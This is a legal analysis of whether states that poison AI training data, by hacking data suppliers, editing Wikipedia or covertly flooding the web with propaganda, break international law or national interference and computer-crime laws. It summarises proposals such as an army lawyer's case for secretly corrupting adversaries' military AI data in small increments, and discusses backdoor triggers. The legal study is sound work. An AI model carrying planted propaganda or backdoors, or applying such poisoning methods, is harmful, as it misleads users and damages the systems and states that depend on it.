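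| Canada (2022) | Depriving, compelling or imposing an outcome | Propaganda is not coercion |
| Czechia (2024) | Intending to deprive the state of control | Propaganda is excluded unless it breaks another rule |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Depriving the state of free and informed choices | False news about elections or health may be unlawful |

Whether a state uses the narrow or the wide definition does little to predict how it treats disinformation. Austria uses the narrow definition, yet its example of a violation is a disinformation campaign about corruption that ends with the government's resignation. Canada and Czechia use the wide definition but exclude propaganda. For text planted in training data, the main disagreement is about whether deceiving the public can amount to coercing the state.

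Costa Rica's answer has some logic, because a state decides through its voters and officials, and people who have been deceived are not choosing freely in any useful sense. Denmark takes the more common view that influencing a voluntary choice differs from compelling one, and that coercion must be designed to have a "decisive impact" on the outcome. Denmark's rule is safer, because domestic politicians also mislead voters, and a ban on deceiving foreigners would need some limit to keep it from covering every slanted broadcast. But the rule would still leave a state free to lie to another country's population on a very large scale, as long as the lies persuade rather than compel.

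States also disagree about whether the coercion has to succeed. The African Union and Costa Rica hold that an unsuccessful attempt is also unlawful. Romania requires a causal link between the coercive act and its effect on the state, and Czechia says such a link has to be considered. For training data, this disagreement may matter more than the definition of coercion, because outsiders can seldom show that planted text changed a model, let alone a government's policy. Under the African Union's position, they would not have to show either effect, but they would still have to prove an attempt at coercion.

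### The four cases under both readings

If the hackers in the intrusion case alter news articles to make chatbots more favourable to their state, neither reading clearly covers the operation. The break-in is hostile, but it does not force a choice on a government or deprive it of control over a public function.

The result could depend on what the altered articles say. They might, for example, teach a model the wrong voter registration deadline for certain districts. New Zealand lists depriving "a significant part of the electorate" of the ability to vote as a possible intervention, and Canada gives a similar example. The attacker would have to plan far ahead, because training is slow, and enough people would have to rely on the chatbot. A government that used the poisoned model to assess taxes or allocate hospital beds would have a better claim, at least on the wider reading, if the errors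 were serious enough to disrupt the service.

Kurosaki (2026) argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that covertly manipulating training data falls outside the British version of the non-intervention rule because it doesn't deprive a state of its freedom of choice over policy. That seems right for a general chatbot, but it is too sweeping for a model that a government uses in its work, because Britain says an operation can be coercive even when nobody can identify a specific act the state was forced into.

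The insertion case is weaker. Officials who rewrite Wikipedia's account of a border dispute are interfering with a subject central to foreign policy, but the neighbouring government remains as free as before to press its claim, so it would struggle to show coercion on either reading. Only a position like Costa Rica's, under which the test is whether choices are informed, would help it much.

Large-scale covert publishing comes closer to prohibited intervention. Austria accepts that a big disinformation campaign may be an intervention if the state behind it intends to compel a change of behaviour. Poland says a wide and targeted campaign may also be one, particularly if it causes civil unrest. Germany would consider applying the term to a campaign that aims to disturb the political system substantially and succeeds, for example by significantly eroding public trust. A network like Pravda might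 have the size and the purpose, but nobody has shown that its effect on chatbots produced anything like these results.

Under almost every published view, state media that operate openly are lawful. Britain says that all states are free to express their views on events in other countries, and Austria distinguishes disinformation campaigns from ordinary public relations. A state broadcaster's articles would amount to intervention only if the broadcaster did something more, such as inciting violence.

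Secrecy matters less in international law than in the everyday idea of foreign interference, since it isn't an element of the Nicaragua test. A state that hides behind 200 fake local news sites may be treated much like one that publishes the same articles under its own name, because in both cases the question is whether it coerced anyone.

### Sovereignty without coercion

A state can breach the duty to respect sovereignty without coercing another state, so the duty could cover some manipulation of training data that the rule against coercive intervention does not. But states disagree about what breaches the duty, and Britain denies that it exists as a separate rule.

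Kurosaki sorts states' positions on sovereignty into three groups. France and the African Union hold that a state breaches sovereignty as soon as it enters computer systems on another's territory without permission, regardless of the effects. Most Western states more closely follow the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts, and see a breach only if there is physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with an inherently governmental function. The third group wants to keep its freedom to operate in foreign networks. Britain accepts sovereignty as a principle but does not think it prohibits anything beyond what the rule of non-intervention already does, and the United States avoids committing itself.

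| Case | Unauthorised entry is enough | Effects are required | No separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Breach on entry | Depends on what the model then does | Lawful unless coercive |
| Insertion | Probably no breach on a site that anyone may edit | Probably no breach, unless agents act inside the country | Lawful unless coercive |
| Covert publishing | No unauthorised entry | Possible breach if it disrupts an election or another state function | Lawful unless coercive |
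| Open state media | No unauthorised entry | Almost certainly no breach | Lawful unless coercive |

The effects test is hard to apply to an intrusion that poisons a model, because the model may behave normally for months. Kurosaki notes that one could argue either way about whether hidden corruption already counts as a loss of functionality. The argument that it does is stronger for a backdoor, which is a defect in the model, than for propaganda. A model that has learned to call Crimea Russian gives a wrong answer on that subject but otherwise works as well as before.

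A state can breach the rule by interfering with another state's government functions, such as holding elections or collecting taxes, even if no computer is damaged. It may also breach the rule by usurping such a function, for instance by sending its police to make arrests abroad. Publishing articles does not usurp a government function, since private people do it all the time. But false instructions about how to vote could interfere with an election, and an accuser would not need to show that anyone meant to coerce the government.

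The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts concluded that propaganda "is generally not a violation of sovereignty". Smulders (2026), in *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, finds this too cautious and wants closer legal scrutiny of how a state behaves. Smulders would judge disinformation by its type, the state function it affects, its audience, its timing and its scale, and would treat malicious intent as a further sign of unlawfulness. Under this approach, a covert campaign that floods a small language with false voting information before an election might well violate sovereignty. The approach sensibly separates the worst cases from ordinary propaganda, but Smulders presents it as a proposal and concedes that states have not settled the matter.

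The experts took a stricter view of operations that a foreign state's agents carry out while physically in the target country, and Smulders applies this to disinformation. An intelligence officer who edits Wikipedia from a hotel in Riga might therefore breach Latvia's sovereignty, while a colleague who makes the same edits from Moscow probably does not, even though a crawler would collect the edits in either case.

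Kurosaki thinks AI will push states towards the strictest position. The United States and Britain now describe AI systems as strategic assets, but the legal views that leave them free to hack others also leave those systems exposed. Kurosaki gives the example of a trial that Britain hosted in 2023 under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Australia and the United States, in which the three countries retrained AI models on drones in flight. If an adversary had broken in and poisoned the data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a breach of sovereignty or for taking countermeasures.

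This argument works well for intrusions but much less well for material published on the open web. Even the strictest rule, the African Union's, depends on unauthorised entry, and a state that publishes a million pages and waits for a crawler has not entered any system. If every government adopted that rule, the legal status of most documented operations would not change.

### The duty to stop others

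Due diligence concerns what a state allows to happen on its territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. The African Union describes this as an obligation and applies it to intervention online.

The rule is attractive because it avoids some of the difficulty with contractors. An accuser who can't prove that Russia ordered the Pravda sites might still show that it knew about them and did nothing. TigerWeb works from occupied Crimea, which Russia controls, and VIGINUM has publicly named the company since 2024, so Russia could not easily claim ignorance. The duty might also reach third countries where operators rent servers, once those countries know how the servers are being used.

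Due diligence eases the problem of attribution, but it requires a state to stop only conduct that violates another state's rights. If covert publishing is neither an intervention nor a breach of sovereignty, Russia may have no duty to prevent it.

Liberal states would also be uncomfortable following a rule that required them to close every website another state considered hostile, because they would soon have to close the sites of exiled journalists.

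### Human rights and the use of force

Human rights law protects people instead of governments, so the legal test for a poisoned chatbot is different. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and to seek and receive information, and it gives citizens the right to vote in genuine elections. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 1996 that voters should be able to form their opinions free from manipulative interference. This standard fits planted text better than anything in the law on intervention because it does not require coercion.

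The right to information is more ambiguous. A state that floods a subject with false pages makes reliable pages harder to find, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading them. The right also applies "regardless of frontiers", so it protects people who want to read foreign state media. A broad ban on collecting such media for training could therefore raise its own human rights problem.

The covenant also recognises peoples' right to self-determination, which includes freely choosing their political status. Some scholars prefer this right as the legal basis for challenging election interference, because the harm is to the people making the choice rather than to computers or officials. But an interference campaign would probably have to distort that choice seriously to violate the right, and a few wrong answers from a chatbot would not do that.

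The larger obstacle is jurisdiction. States owe these duties mainly to people on their territory or under their control, and a Latvian who asks a chatbot a question is not under Russia's control in the usual sense. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, makes this point about data poisoning in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). White adds that the need to prove attribution and the law's focus on individuals also limit the law's reach.

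The UN Charter bans the use of force, but a cyber operation would normally count as force only if its effects were comparable to those of a physical attack, such as deaths or destroyed equipment. Poisoning the training data of a model that guides weapons or runs a power station could have such effects, while propaganda in a chatbot does not. Whether the poisoning was a use of force would then depend on the physical harm, regardless of how the bad data reached the model.

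### What the military lawyers say

*Articles of War*, a blog of the US Military Academy at West Point, has published much of the legal debate on data poisoning. Most of its articles consider poisoning the models behind an enemy's drones or intelligence analysis, a different target from the Pravda network's.

In a 2024 article in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that the United States could often lawfully poison the data that China uses to develop AI. In their view, such an operation would rarely amount to force, and whether it was an intervention would depend on the intended result. Poisoning might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or take away a protected prerogative, but a carefully limited operation to slow China's progress might not be. They compare sabotage with espionage because no rule of international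 law forbids either in itself.

Corn and Jensen's short analysis considers the rules on force and intervention, but not whether sovereignty is a separate rule that these operations could violate. Smulders lists Corn among the experts who doubt that such a rule exists. The conclusion that international law would not "otherwise" bar these operations therefore depends on a view that the African Union, France and most European governments reject. For them, a break-in to corrupt Chinese data could be unlawful even if it coerced nobody. Corn and Jensen also say that they are not advocating such operations, and China could use the same reasoning against American developers.

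White is more concerned about gaps in the law. The law of armed conflict applies once fighting begins, but an attacker poisons data long before that, and the later harm doesn't bring the earlier act under that law. White proposes the Martens Clause as a guide. The clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty on the laws of war, says that principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience still protect people in cases the treaties don't cover. White would ask how foreseeable the harm was, how essential the affected system is, and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

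White acknowledges that the orthodox view confines the clause to armed conflict, and that applying it before a conflict begins would not produce clear rules. The clause is most useful for an intrusion that corrupts medical or humanitarian data, where the danger to people is plain. It offers little guidance on a chatbot that repeats a false story about a politician. Answers to White's questions might persuade a government to hold back, but they would not give a court a prohibition to apply.

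White also reports that Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, said that data poisoning falls into a legal gap. However, Bobenrieth's account of an expert panel, Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), treats poisoning mainly as a risk that commanders must guard against when they use AI in war, and says that for now "the question is not where the law is lacking". White may have been referring to another piece by Bobenrieth. The two positions are compatible in any case, because the panel discussed operations during a war and White is concerned with the years before one.

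In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Aaron Conti, another US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI, so that a drone might, for instance, mistake American vehicles for something else. Conti writes that using a compromised engineer on the other side would be the surest method but also the riskiest. Small distortions added over time would be harder to detect than a single large change.

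Conti's legal basis is Title 50 of the US Code, which allows covert action if the president approves it and Congress is notified. An operation that is lawful under American law could still be unlawful towards the country that receives the poisoned data, and Conti says little about intervention or sovereignty. Conti also borrows principles from the law of war, such as targeting only military systems, but accepts that they aren't binding in peacetime.

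Conti acknowledges that adversaries could retaliate, and that the United States is particularly exposed because its military uses open, commercial and foreign datasets. Conti also admits that such operations could erode trust in AI worldwide, but considers national security a sufficient justification.

These are one officer's personal views and don't show that the United States has adopted the idea, but they do show why a general ban on poisoning would be hard to negotiate. A government has little reason to give up the option of poisoning if it wants that option for itself or suspects that its rivals will keep it. Similarly, states constantly complain about espionage but have never agreed to outlaw it.

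A narrower ban covering only civilian models might attract more support, since Conti already wants to spare civilian systems. One difficulty is that, as White points out, developers mix and reuse datasets across military and civilian systems, so poisoned data meant for one may end up in the other. Another is that the American definition of covert action, as Conti quotes it, includes influencing "political" and "economic" conditions abroad as well as military ones, so the authority Conti would use against a drone could, in principle, also cover planting political text.

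### The UN's eleven norms

In 2015, a UN expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' conduct in cyberspace, and another group reaffirmed them in 2021. Some cover cooperation, help for states under attack, the reporting of software flaws and respect for human rights online. Three others matter most for training data.

Under the supply-chain norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the security of digital products, and should seek to prevent "harmful hidden functions". A training corpus is a component of an AI product much as a code library is, so the norm fits an intrusion at a data supplier well. A backdoor very nearly matches the definition of a harmful hidden function. An article on a Pravda site is hard to describe in those terms, because it is bad data rather than a function, and it was in public view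 when the developer collected it.

Under another norm, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its use. Each state decides what counts as critical, typically including hospitals, power grids and sometimes election systems. Poisoning a hospital's diagnostic model could fall under this norm. Poisoning a general chatbot probably would not, even if millions of people use it, unless a government had designated the chatbot as critical or built it into an essential service. The norm also covers only activity "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law, so its scope depends on the earlier dispute about what those obligations are.

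The norm on territory, the voluntary counterpart of due diligence, has the same limit. Under this norm, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts, so it applies only when another rule makes the act wrongful.

The norms are therefore most useful against intrusions that manipulate training data, though nobody has publicly documented one. They add little against covert publishing. Their advantage is political, because governments that would never sign a treaty have accepted them, and a state can cite the supply-chain norm without first resolving whether sovereignty is a rule of international law.

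### Training data at the UN in 2026

The UN now has a permanent forum for these questions, the Global Mechanism. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, traces it to General Assembly resolution 80/16, which endorsed the final report of an earlier working group. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, the mechanism covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity development, and holds a review conference every five years. It takes all decisions by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

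According to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, the working group's final report of July 2025 noted a need to secure AI systems and the data used to train them. Several delegations returned to the subject at the Global Mechanism's first substantive session, held from 20 to 24 July 2026. *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (United Nations, 2026), an automatic transcript, records Estonia's warning about attacks on AI systems "through manipulation or poisoning". Mexico mentioned data integrity and the AI supply chain, Colombia raised attacks on AI systems themselves, and Singapore spoke of the need to "defend AI as a target".

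These brief remarks concerned the security of AI systems in general. Most delegations that mentioned AI were worried about attackers using it, for example to write phishing messages or find software flaws. Estonia came closest to discussing data poisoning but did not connect it with propaganda on the open web.

Delegations also disagreed about whether AI needs new norms. Türkiye suggested considering voluntary norms and safeguards for the most capable models. Switzerland saw no need, because the existing norms are not tied to any technology. New Zealand warned against duplicating the UN's other talks on AI, according to the UN transcript for the following day. The United States said it wanted the eleven norms put into practice and rejected new binding agreements, arguing that some of the states in the room were attacking others.

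On 22 July, the campaign group Access Now asked the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security to address AI security and protect human rights (CADE, *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, 2026). The forum's next opportunity to discuss these issues is the meeting of its two thematic groups, planned for 7 to 11 December 2026. Ransomware and critical infrastructure are popular candidates for the agenda, so training data may get little time.

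### When content itself is the threat

Some governments would readily call planted text a violation, because they regard hostile content itself as a security threat. Russia speaks of "international information security", a broader idea than Western cyber security, which mainly concerns protecting computers and networks. At the July session it said the greatest danger was the use of digital technology to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the session, stresses Moscow's call for legally binding agreements.

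China's published position is that no state should support separatists in using digital technology to undermine another state's territorial integrity, national security or "social stability". Cuba told the July session that spreading fake news and distorting reality for political purposes was a tool of interference. Iran complained of "cognitive operations", and its armed forces have said that shaping public opinion on the eve of an election may be a gross intervention.

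Diplomats accepted long ago that words from abroad could wrong a state, although they were thinking of incitement and revolt. Smulders traces bans on subversive propaganda from the French Revolution through a 1936 convention on radio broadcasting. In 1949 the UN General Assembly urged states not to foment civil strife or subvert "the will of the people in any State".

Liberal governments resist the broader version because other governments could abuse it. If content that threatens social stability counts as an attack, a government can treat foreign reporting on its prisons as an attack and present censorship as self-defence. A rule against feeding such content to AI models would have the same flaw, since the Russian government would readily label BBC articles as data poisoning.

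Liberal states do worry about disinformation. Albania, which aligned itself with the EU's statement in July, described attempts to spread it on Telegram after cyberattacks on its institutions. These states usually compromise by objecting to the deception, the coordination or the accompanying hack, but not to the opinion being spread. This approach works reasonably well for policy terms such as foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), but less well in the law of intervention, where most governments still treat coercion as a requirement.

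If Russia is behind a covert network that feeds propaganda about Ukraine to foreign chatbots, the network should be an obvious case of interference under Russia's own stated principles. Somewhat absurdly, it would normally be lawful propaganda under the published positions of Canada and Czechia, whose citizens are among the potential targets.

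## Applying national foreign-interference and computer-crime offences

Most national interference offences depend on secrecy, which matters little in the international law of intervention. In the UK and Australia, it is usually enough to show that a person acting for a foreign power used secret or deceptive means to try to influence politics, even if the attempt failed. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone coerced the state. The main offences also don't require proof that a model changed, which is the hardest evidence to get.

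These offences do not mention AI or training data, so courts would have to decide how words such as "misrepresentation" and "covert" apply to a web page that a crawler collects before any person reads it.

### Britain

Section 13 of the *National Security Act 2023* makes it an offence to engage in "prohibited conduct" linked to a foreign power while intending to cause an "interference effect" or being reckless about causing one. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

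Prohibited conduct means committing any offence, coercing someone or making a misrepresentation. For planted text, misrepresentation matters most. A statement counts as one only if a reasonable person would consider it false or misleading and the defendant knows or intends it to be. Using a false identity can count, as can presenting true information misleadingly.

The link to a foreign power is far easier to prove than "effective control", the test that the International Court of Justice applies to states. Section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023* covers conduct that a foreign power instigates, directs, agrees to or pays for, even through a chain of companies, if the defendant knew this or should have known. A person with no such link also meets the condition if they intend to benefit a foreign power. The offence can therefore cover volunteers for whom no state is responsible under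 international law. John Mark Dougan's speech in Moscow about changing "worldwide AI" would be useful evidence of that intention, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that he made a misrepresentation and that he intended or risked an effect on Britain.

Interference effects include interfering with how people take part in elections, affecting how officials do their work, and "prejudicing the safety or interests of the United Kingdom". The last is very broad and could cover articles meant to weaken British support for Ukraine, especially as British judges have traditionally largely let the government define the state's interests.

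The intrusion case satisfies the conduct requirement because hacking is an offence. The insertion case also satisfies it, because an official who poses as a volunteer on Wikipedia misrepresents who is editing and why. But if the article is about a border dispute between two other countries, the prosecution may struggle to identify a British interest.

The misrepresentation has to be material to the interference effect, which may be hard to show for covert publishing because the main lie on a fake local news site is often about who runs it. When a chatbot retrieves the page and cites it, that lie is clearly material, because the user sees what looks like an independent source. But training mostly removes the source, so a defence lawyer could argue that the model would have learned the same sentences from a site labelled as Russian. The best reply is that the disguise helped the page get into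 the corpus. The developers of TildeOpen, for instance, removed blacklisted domains, so an article was more likely to be kept if it appeared under an unfamiliar name than under RT's. This problem does not arise if the article itself contains a claim that the operator knew to be false.

State media that publish openly are not fully exempt either, because a broadcaster that knowingly publishes a falsehood makes a misrepresentation even if it does so under its own name. But a prosecutor would have to prove that someone at RT knew the story about American laboratories was false and intended or risked an effect on Britain. Slanted reporting would be lawful if the person responsible believed it.

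### Australia, Canada and Singapore

Australia's foreign-interference offence is in section 92.2 of the *Criminal Code Act 1995* (February 2024 version). The defendant must act for or with a foreign principal, or under its direction, funding or supervision. Foreign principals include governments, political organisations and the companies they control. The defendant must intend to influence a political process or the exercise of a democratic right, to support foreign intelligence activities or to prejudice national security. Some part of the conduct must also be covert, deceptive or threatening. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or 15 if the defendant was only reckless.

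Covert conduct is enough for the Australian offence, so a prosecutor doesn't need to prove a lie. This makes the offence easier to apply to the Pravda network, which hides who runs its sites but mostly republishes other people's words. The Code does not define "covert", and *The Weight of a Word* (Ross, 2025) examines how the word affects whether the offences are proportionate. An honest publisher who merely fails to advertise a foreign grant could be committing a crime under a broad reading, but not under a narrow one. The Pravda sites' conduct would probably count as covert under both.

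Canada has a similar offence with a heavier maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Section 20.4 of the *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act*, a 1985 statute that Parliament renamed and extended in 2024, covers "surreptitious or deceptive conduct" at the direction of, or in association with, a foreign entity. The defendant must intend to influence a political or governmental process, the governance of education or the exercise of a democratic right in Canada.

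Section 20.2 of the Canadian Act makes it an offence to commit another indictable (serious) offence for a foreign entity. Hacking a data supplier for a foreign state would fall under this section whether or not the hacker wanted to influence politics. In the insertion and covert-publishing cases, prosecutors would use section 20.4 and have to prove a political aim in Canada.

Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 is the closest of these laws to the subject because it concerns electronic communications. According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, its offences apply to people who "covertly and knowingly" act against the public interest for a foreign principal. The ministry says they don't cover unintentional acts or foreigners who make "open and attributable comments". A foreign ministry that secretly ran a fake Singaporean news site would risk prosecution, but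 a state broadcaster publishing under its own name would not.

The aggravated offence in section 18 of the Singaporean Act, which Ibrahim explained to parliament in *Second Reading of Foreign Interference Countermeasures Bill*, requires the defendant to try to influence another person to do something in Singapore that harms its public interest, without disclosing the link to the foreign principal. Australia also has an offence based on a targeted person. These offences fit an agent who cultivates a politician, or perhaps an editor, but they fit the manipulation of training data badly, because a model is not a person and whoever manipulates the data does not know who will later question the chatbot.

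### France and the registration laws

France has no general offence of foreign interference. *Amendement no CL27* (Tanguy, 2024) proposed one, with up to seven years in prison for foreigners who deliberately intervene to harm the nation's fundamental interests, its information systems or the integrity of its elections. *Amendement no CL28*, by the same deputy, covered French people acting for such foreigners. Both failed. Neither required secrecy or deception, so a prosecutor might have used them against a foreign newspaper for an openly hostile editorial before an election.

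Parliament instead passed *LOI no 2024-850 du 25 juillet 2024*, which requires people who carry out influence activities for a foreign principal to declare them to the authority that oversees transparency in public life. Cahiers français' *La Prévention des ingérences étrangères en France* (2024) lists algorithmic surveillance and asset freezes among the law's other measures. In a 2024 circular, the Ministère de la Justice presents the duty to declare as part of the law's criminal provisions. The law also raises the maximum penalties for many ordinary offences, including computer crimes, if the offender meant to serve a foreign power.

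A French prosecutor has a strong case against a hacker but a much weaker one against a covert publisher. VIGINUM could call the Pravda network "foreign digital interference", but that administrative finding does not correspond to an offence in the penal code. An older offence, giving the French authorities false information to serve a foreign power, might apply if someone poisoned a model that a ministry relies on. However, it would be hard to show that publishing a web page amounts to giving information to the ministry.

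Britain and Canada have registration schemes as well as interference offences. Part 4 of Britain's *National Security Act 2023* requires people to register certain arrangements made with foreign powers, and makes it an offence to carry out political influence activities in the country under an unregistered arrangement. Canada created its registry through the *Countering Foreign Interference Act*. Global News' *Narrow foreign agent rules may create gaps* reports that the Canadian duty to register covers publishing information about political processes, with penalties of up to $1 million and five years in prison.

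Registration laws apply regardless of who was deceived. A contractor in Toronto who secretly runs websites for a foreign ministry breaks the law by not registering, whether people or crawlers read the sites. These laws are nearly useless against a contractor who stays abroad, for example in Crimea.

### Is it possible to deceive a crawler?

A defendant could argue that a crawler cannot be deceived because it has no beliefs. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 addresses this problem for fraud by providing that a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a machine, even if no human is involved. The interference offence has no such clause, so the defence could argue that Parliament knew how to cover machines and chose not to.

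That argument would probably fail. The British test is whether a reasonable person would consider the statement false or misleading, so nobody needs to have believed it. People can also read the Pravda pages, even if few do. The argument would be stronger if a site showed ordinary visitors harmless articles and served the propaganda only to crawlers, although few judges would want to reward an operator for the extra concealment.

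Australia's *Criminal Code Act 1995* defines deception to include getting a computer to respond in a way that the person had no authority to bring about. This plainly covers a hacker who makes a supplier's server overwrite its own archive. It applies less clearly to someone who puts poisoned data on a public page, because a crawler that downloads the page is doing what its owner set it up to do, and the publisher needs no special authority to have a page downloaded.

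A prosecutor could instead point to the model's later answer and argue that the developer never authorised an outsider to determine what the chatbot says about Ukraine. This argument works well for a backdoor, because only the attacker wanted the response that the trigger phrase produces. It works less well for ordinary propaganda, because a developer who trains a model on billions of web pages expects its answers to reflect what people have written, and it is hard to separate authorised from unauthorised influence. If the clause covered every publisher who hoped to change a chatbot's answers, it would also cover the marketing firms that sell "generative engine optimization".

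Australian and Canadian prosecutors can avoid most of this by proving secrecy instead of deception, because conduct can be covert or surreptitious even if nobody is fooled.

Manipulating training data also affects people. The developer's staff decide which sites to exclude, and a disguised site can defeat that decision even if no employee ever looks at it. A user of the AI system may believe a false answer. In the intrusion case, the customer who receives an altered archive believes that the articles are genuine. Prosecutors would do better to build a case around one of these people than to argue about whether a crawler can be deceived.

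### Proving a political aim years in advance

Training is slow, so a page planted in 2026 might not affect voters until the British general election due by 2029. When publishing the page, the operator may not know who the candidates will be or which models people will use.

Foreign-interference offences can apply even when the intended interference is general. In Britain, an interference effect may relate to political processes in general, so the prosecution need not name an election. In Australia, preparing for foreign interference is an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, even if the person has no specific offence in mind and nothing comes of the plan.

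In December 2023 a Melbourne jury returned the first conviction under the Australian law, finding Di Sanh Duong, a businessman with links to the Chinese Communist Party, guilty of preparing for foreign interference. The case concerned a donation of about A$37,000 to a hospital, which prosecutors said Duong used to cultivate a federal minister he hoped to influence later. They didn't have to show that the minister did anything for China. Planting text for a future model also happens before any influence occurs, but the prosecution had Duong's own statements about the minister, and nobody has published comparable messages from TigerWeb.

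The prosecution also doesn't have to prove that the operator was thinking about AI. Someone who secretly runs a fake news site for a foreign state to mislead human voters already has the necessary political intention. Whether TigerWeb had crawlers or search engines in mind therefore matters much less to a prosecutor than to researchers. It becomes important only if the sites have so few human readers that AI is the only plausible connection to politics.

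A contractor who argues that it acted only for money has a better defence than one who argues that it had no interest in AI. If TigerWeb published millions of articles because a client paid by volume, its staff may not have cared whether they influenced anybody. In Britain and Australia, recklessness would often be enough, and publicity about the grooming of AI models makes it harder to deny knowing the risk. Canada's section 20.4 requires intent, so a contractor interested only in the fee has a better chance of avoiding liability there.

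### Operators abroad

The British offence applies to conduct "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", so the courts have jurisdiction over someone who runs a fake British news site from Crimea.

Australia's foreign-interference offence may be harder to apply to conduct abroad. Espionage and sabotage have the Code's widest form of jurisdiction, which covers anybody anywhere. Foreign interference has a narrower form, which generally requires that some of the conduct or its result occur in Australia, or that the defendant be an Australian citizen, resident or company. Under the Code, a "result" seems to mean one that is an element of the offence. Foreign interference has no such element, because the intention to influence is enough. This makes the offence easier to prove, but an effect in Australia may not be enough to establish jurisdiction.

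Sending an electronic communication into Australia counts as conduct partly in Australia. A prosecutor could rely on this if an Australian opened a Pravda page, or if the operators posted on an Australian forum. The argument is weaker when an American crawler collects the page from a Russian server and an American company trains a model on it, because the text may reach Australia only two years later, reworded as part of a chatbot's answer.

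Having jurisdiction doesn't mean a state can arrest the suspects. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, and neither Ukraine nor its allies can make arrests in occupied Crimea. An indictment can still restrict a suspect's travel and put evidence on the public record, but the people police can arrest are likely to be local helpers, such as a translator, a domain registrant or a paid Wikipedia editor. In Britain, helpers who join a course of conduct can be guilty even if someone else makes the misrepresentation, provided the helpers expected it.

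Britain has since made it easier to prosecute helpers. The government's factsheet on the *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a power to designate bodies engaged in state threat activity, with offences for supporting or benefiting from them. Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026) records that the first designations, of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and two other bodies, took effect on 17 July 2026. None of the three is a web contractor, but if the government designated a company like TigerWeb, prosecutors could charge a British helper without proving that any particular article was an act of interference.

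### The United States

The United States has no general offence of foreign interference, and one that punished content would face serious constitutional objections. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required people to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, establishing that Americans have a right to receive such material. Foreigners abroad have no comparable right to send it, but a law against publishing it would still affect American readers. Federal prosecutors therefore rely on laws about undisclosed agents and fraud.

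The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires people who carry out political activities or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and to label their material. Wilfully failing to do so is punishable by up to five years in prison. RT's American production company registered in 2017. FARA would cover an American who secretly ran propaganda sites for Russia, but not TigerWeb's staff in Crimea, because they don't act within the United States. Even when a publisher complies, software that extracts the main text of a page can drop a notice at the bottom, so the article enters the corpus without the disclosure.

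Section 951 of the federal criminal code applies to people who agree to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The work doesn't have to be political, so the section could cover someone in Ohio paid by a foreign intelligence service to rewrite Wikipedia articles. Payment without direction or control would not be enough.

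Conspiracy to defraud the United States has the broadest scope because it includes agreements to obstruct the government's lawful work by deceit. In 2018, prosecutors used it against 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that posed as American activists online. They argued that the defendants had prevented officials from enforcing the rules on foreign agents and election spending. A judge accepted the theory, even without proof that the defendants had violated those rules themselves. But US authorities could not arrest the accused individuals, and in 2020 the government dropped the charges against the only company that had appeared in court.

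This is the most promising American charge against covert publishing from abroad. Prosecutors would still need evidence that the operators agreed to deceive American officials or regulators, not only readers. The operators of a network that covers dozens of countries and copies its American pages from Telegram might not have thought about those officials at all.

Enforcement policy has made most such cases unlikely since February 2025. In a memorandum that month, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", and otherwise to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. The memorandum also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In September 2024, prosecutors had charged two RT employees with conspiring to violate FARA by secretly funding a Tennessee company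 that published political videos. They might not bring that case under the new policy, and they would have even less reason to bring one about fake websites with hardly any readers.

The memorandum did not repeal any statute, so a later administration could still prosecute conduct from 2026, generally within five years. That is long enough for planted text to reach a released model, but the five years normally run from the conduct rather than from the model's first false answer.

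### Why a break-in is the easy case

Computer-crime law protects systems and data regardless of who attacks them or why. If hackers break into a training-data supplier's servers and rewrite news articles, prosecutors need to show only that the defendants lacked permission and knowingly broke in or altered data. They do not have to prove that the hackers acted for a foreign principal or had a political aim, or that any chatbot repeated the articles.

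Countries widely agree that breaking into computers and tampering with their data should be crimes. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers and intentionally causing unauthorised damage, which includes impairing the integrity of data. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised access and unauthorised acts meant to impair a program or the reliability of data. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty, has about 80 parties, though Russia and China have not joined. It requires its parties to criminalise illegal access and the alteration of data "without right", and to help one another investigate.

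A person who publishes on their own site doesn't gain access to anyone else's computer. The crawler requests the page and copies it. The site's owner may write anything there that the law otherwise allows, so a charge of unauthorised access would fail even if the owner hoped to corrupt models trained on the page.

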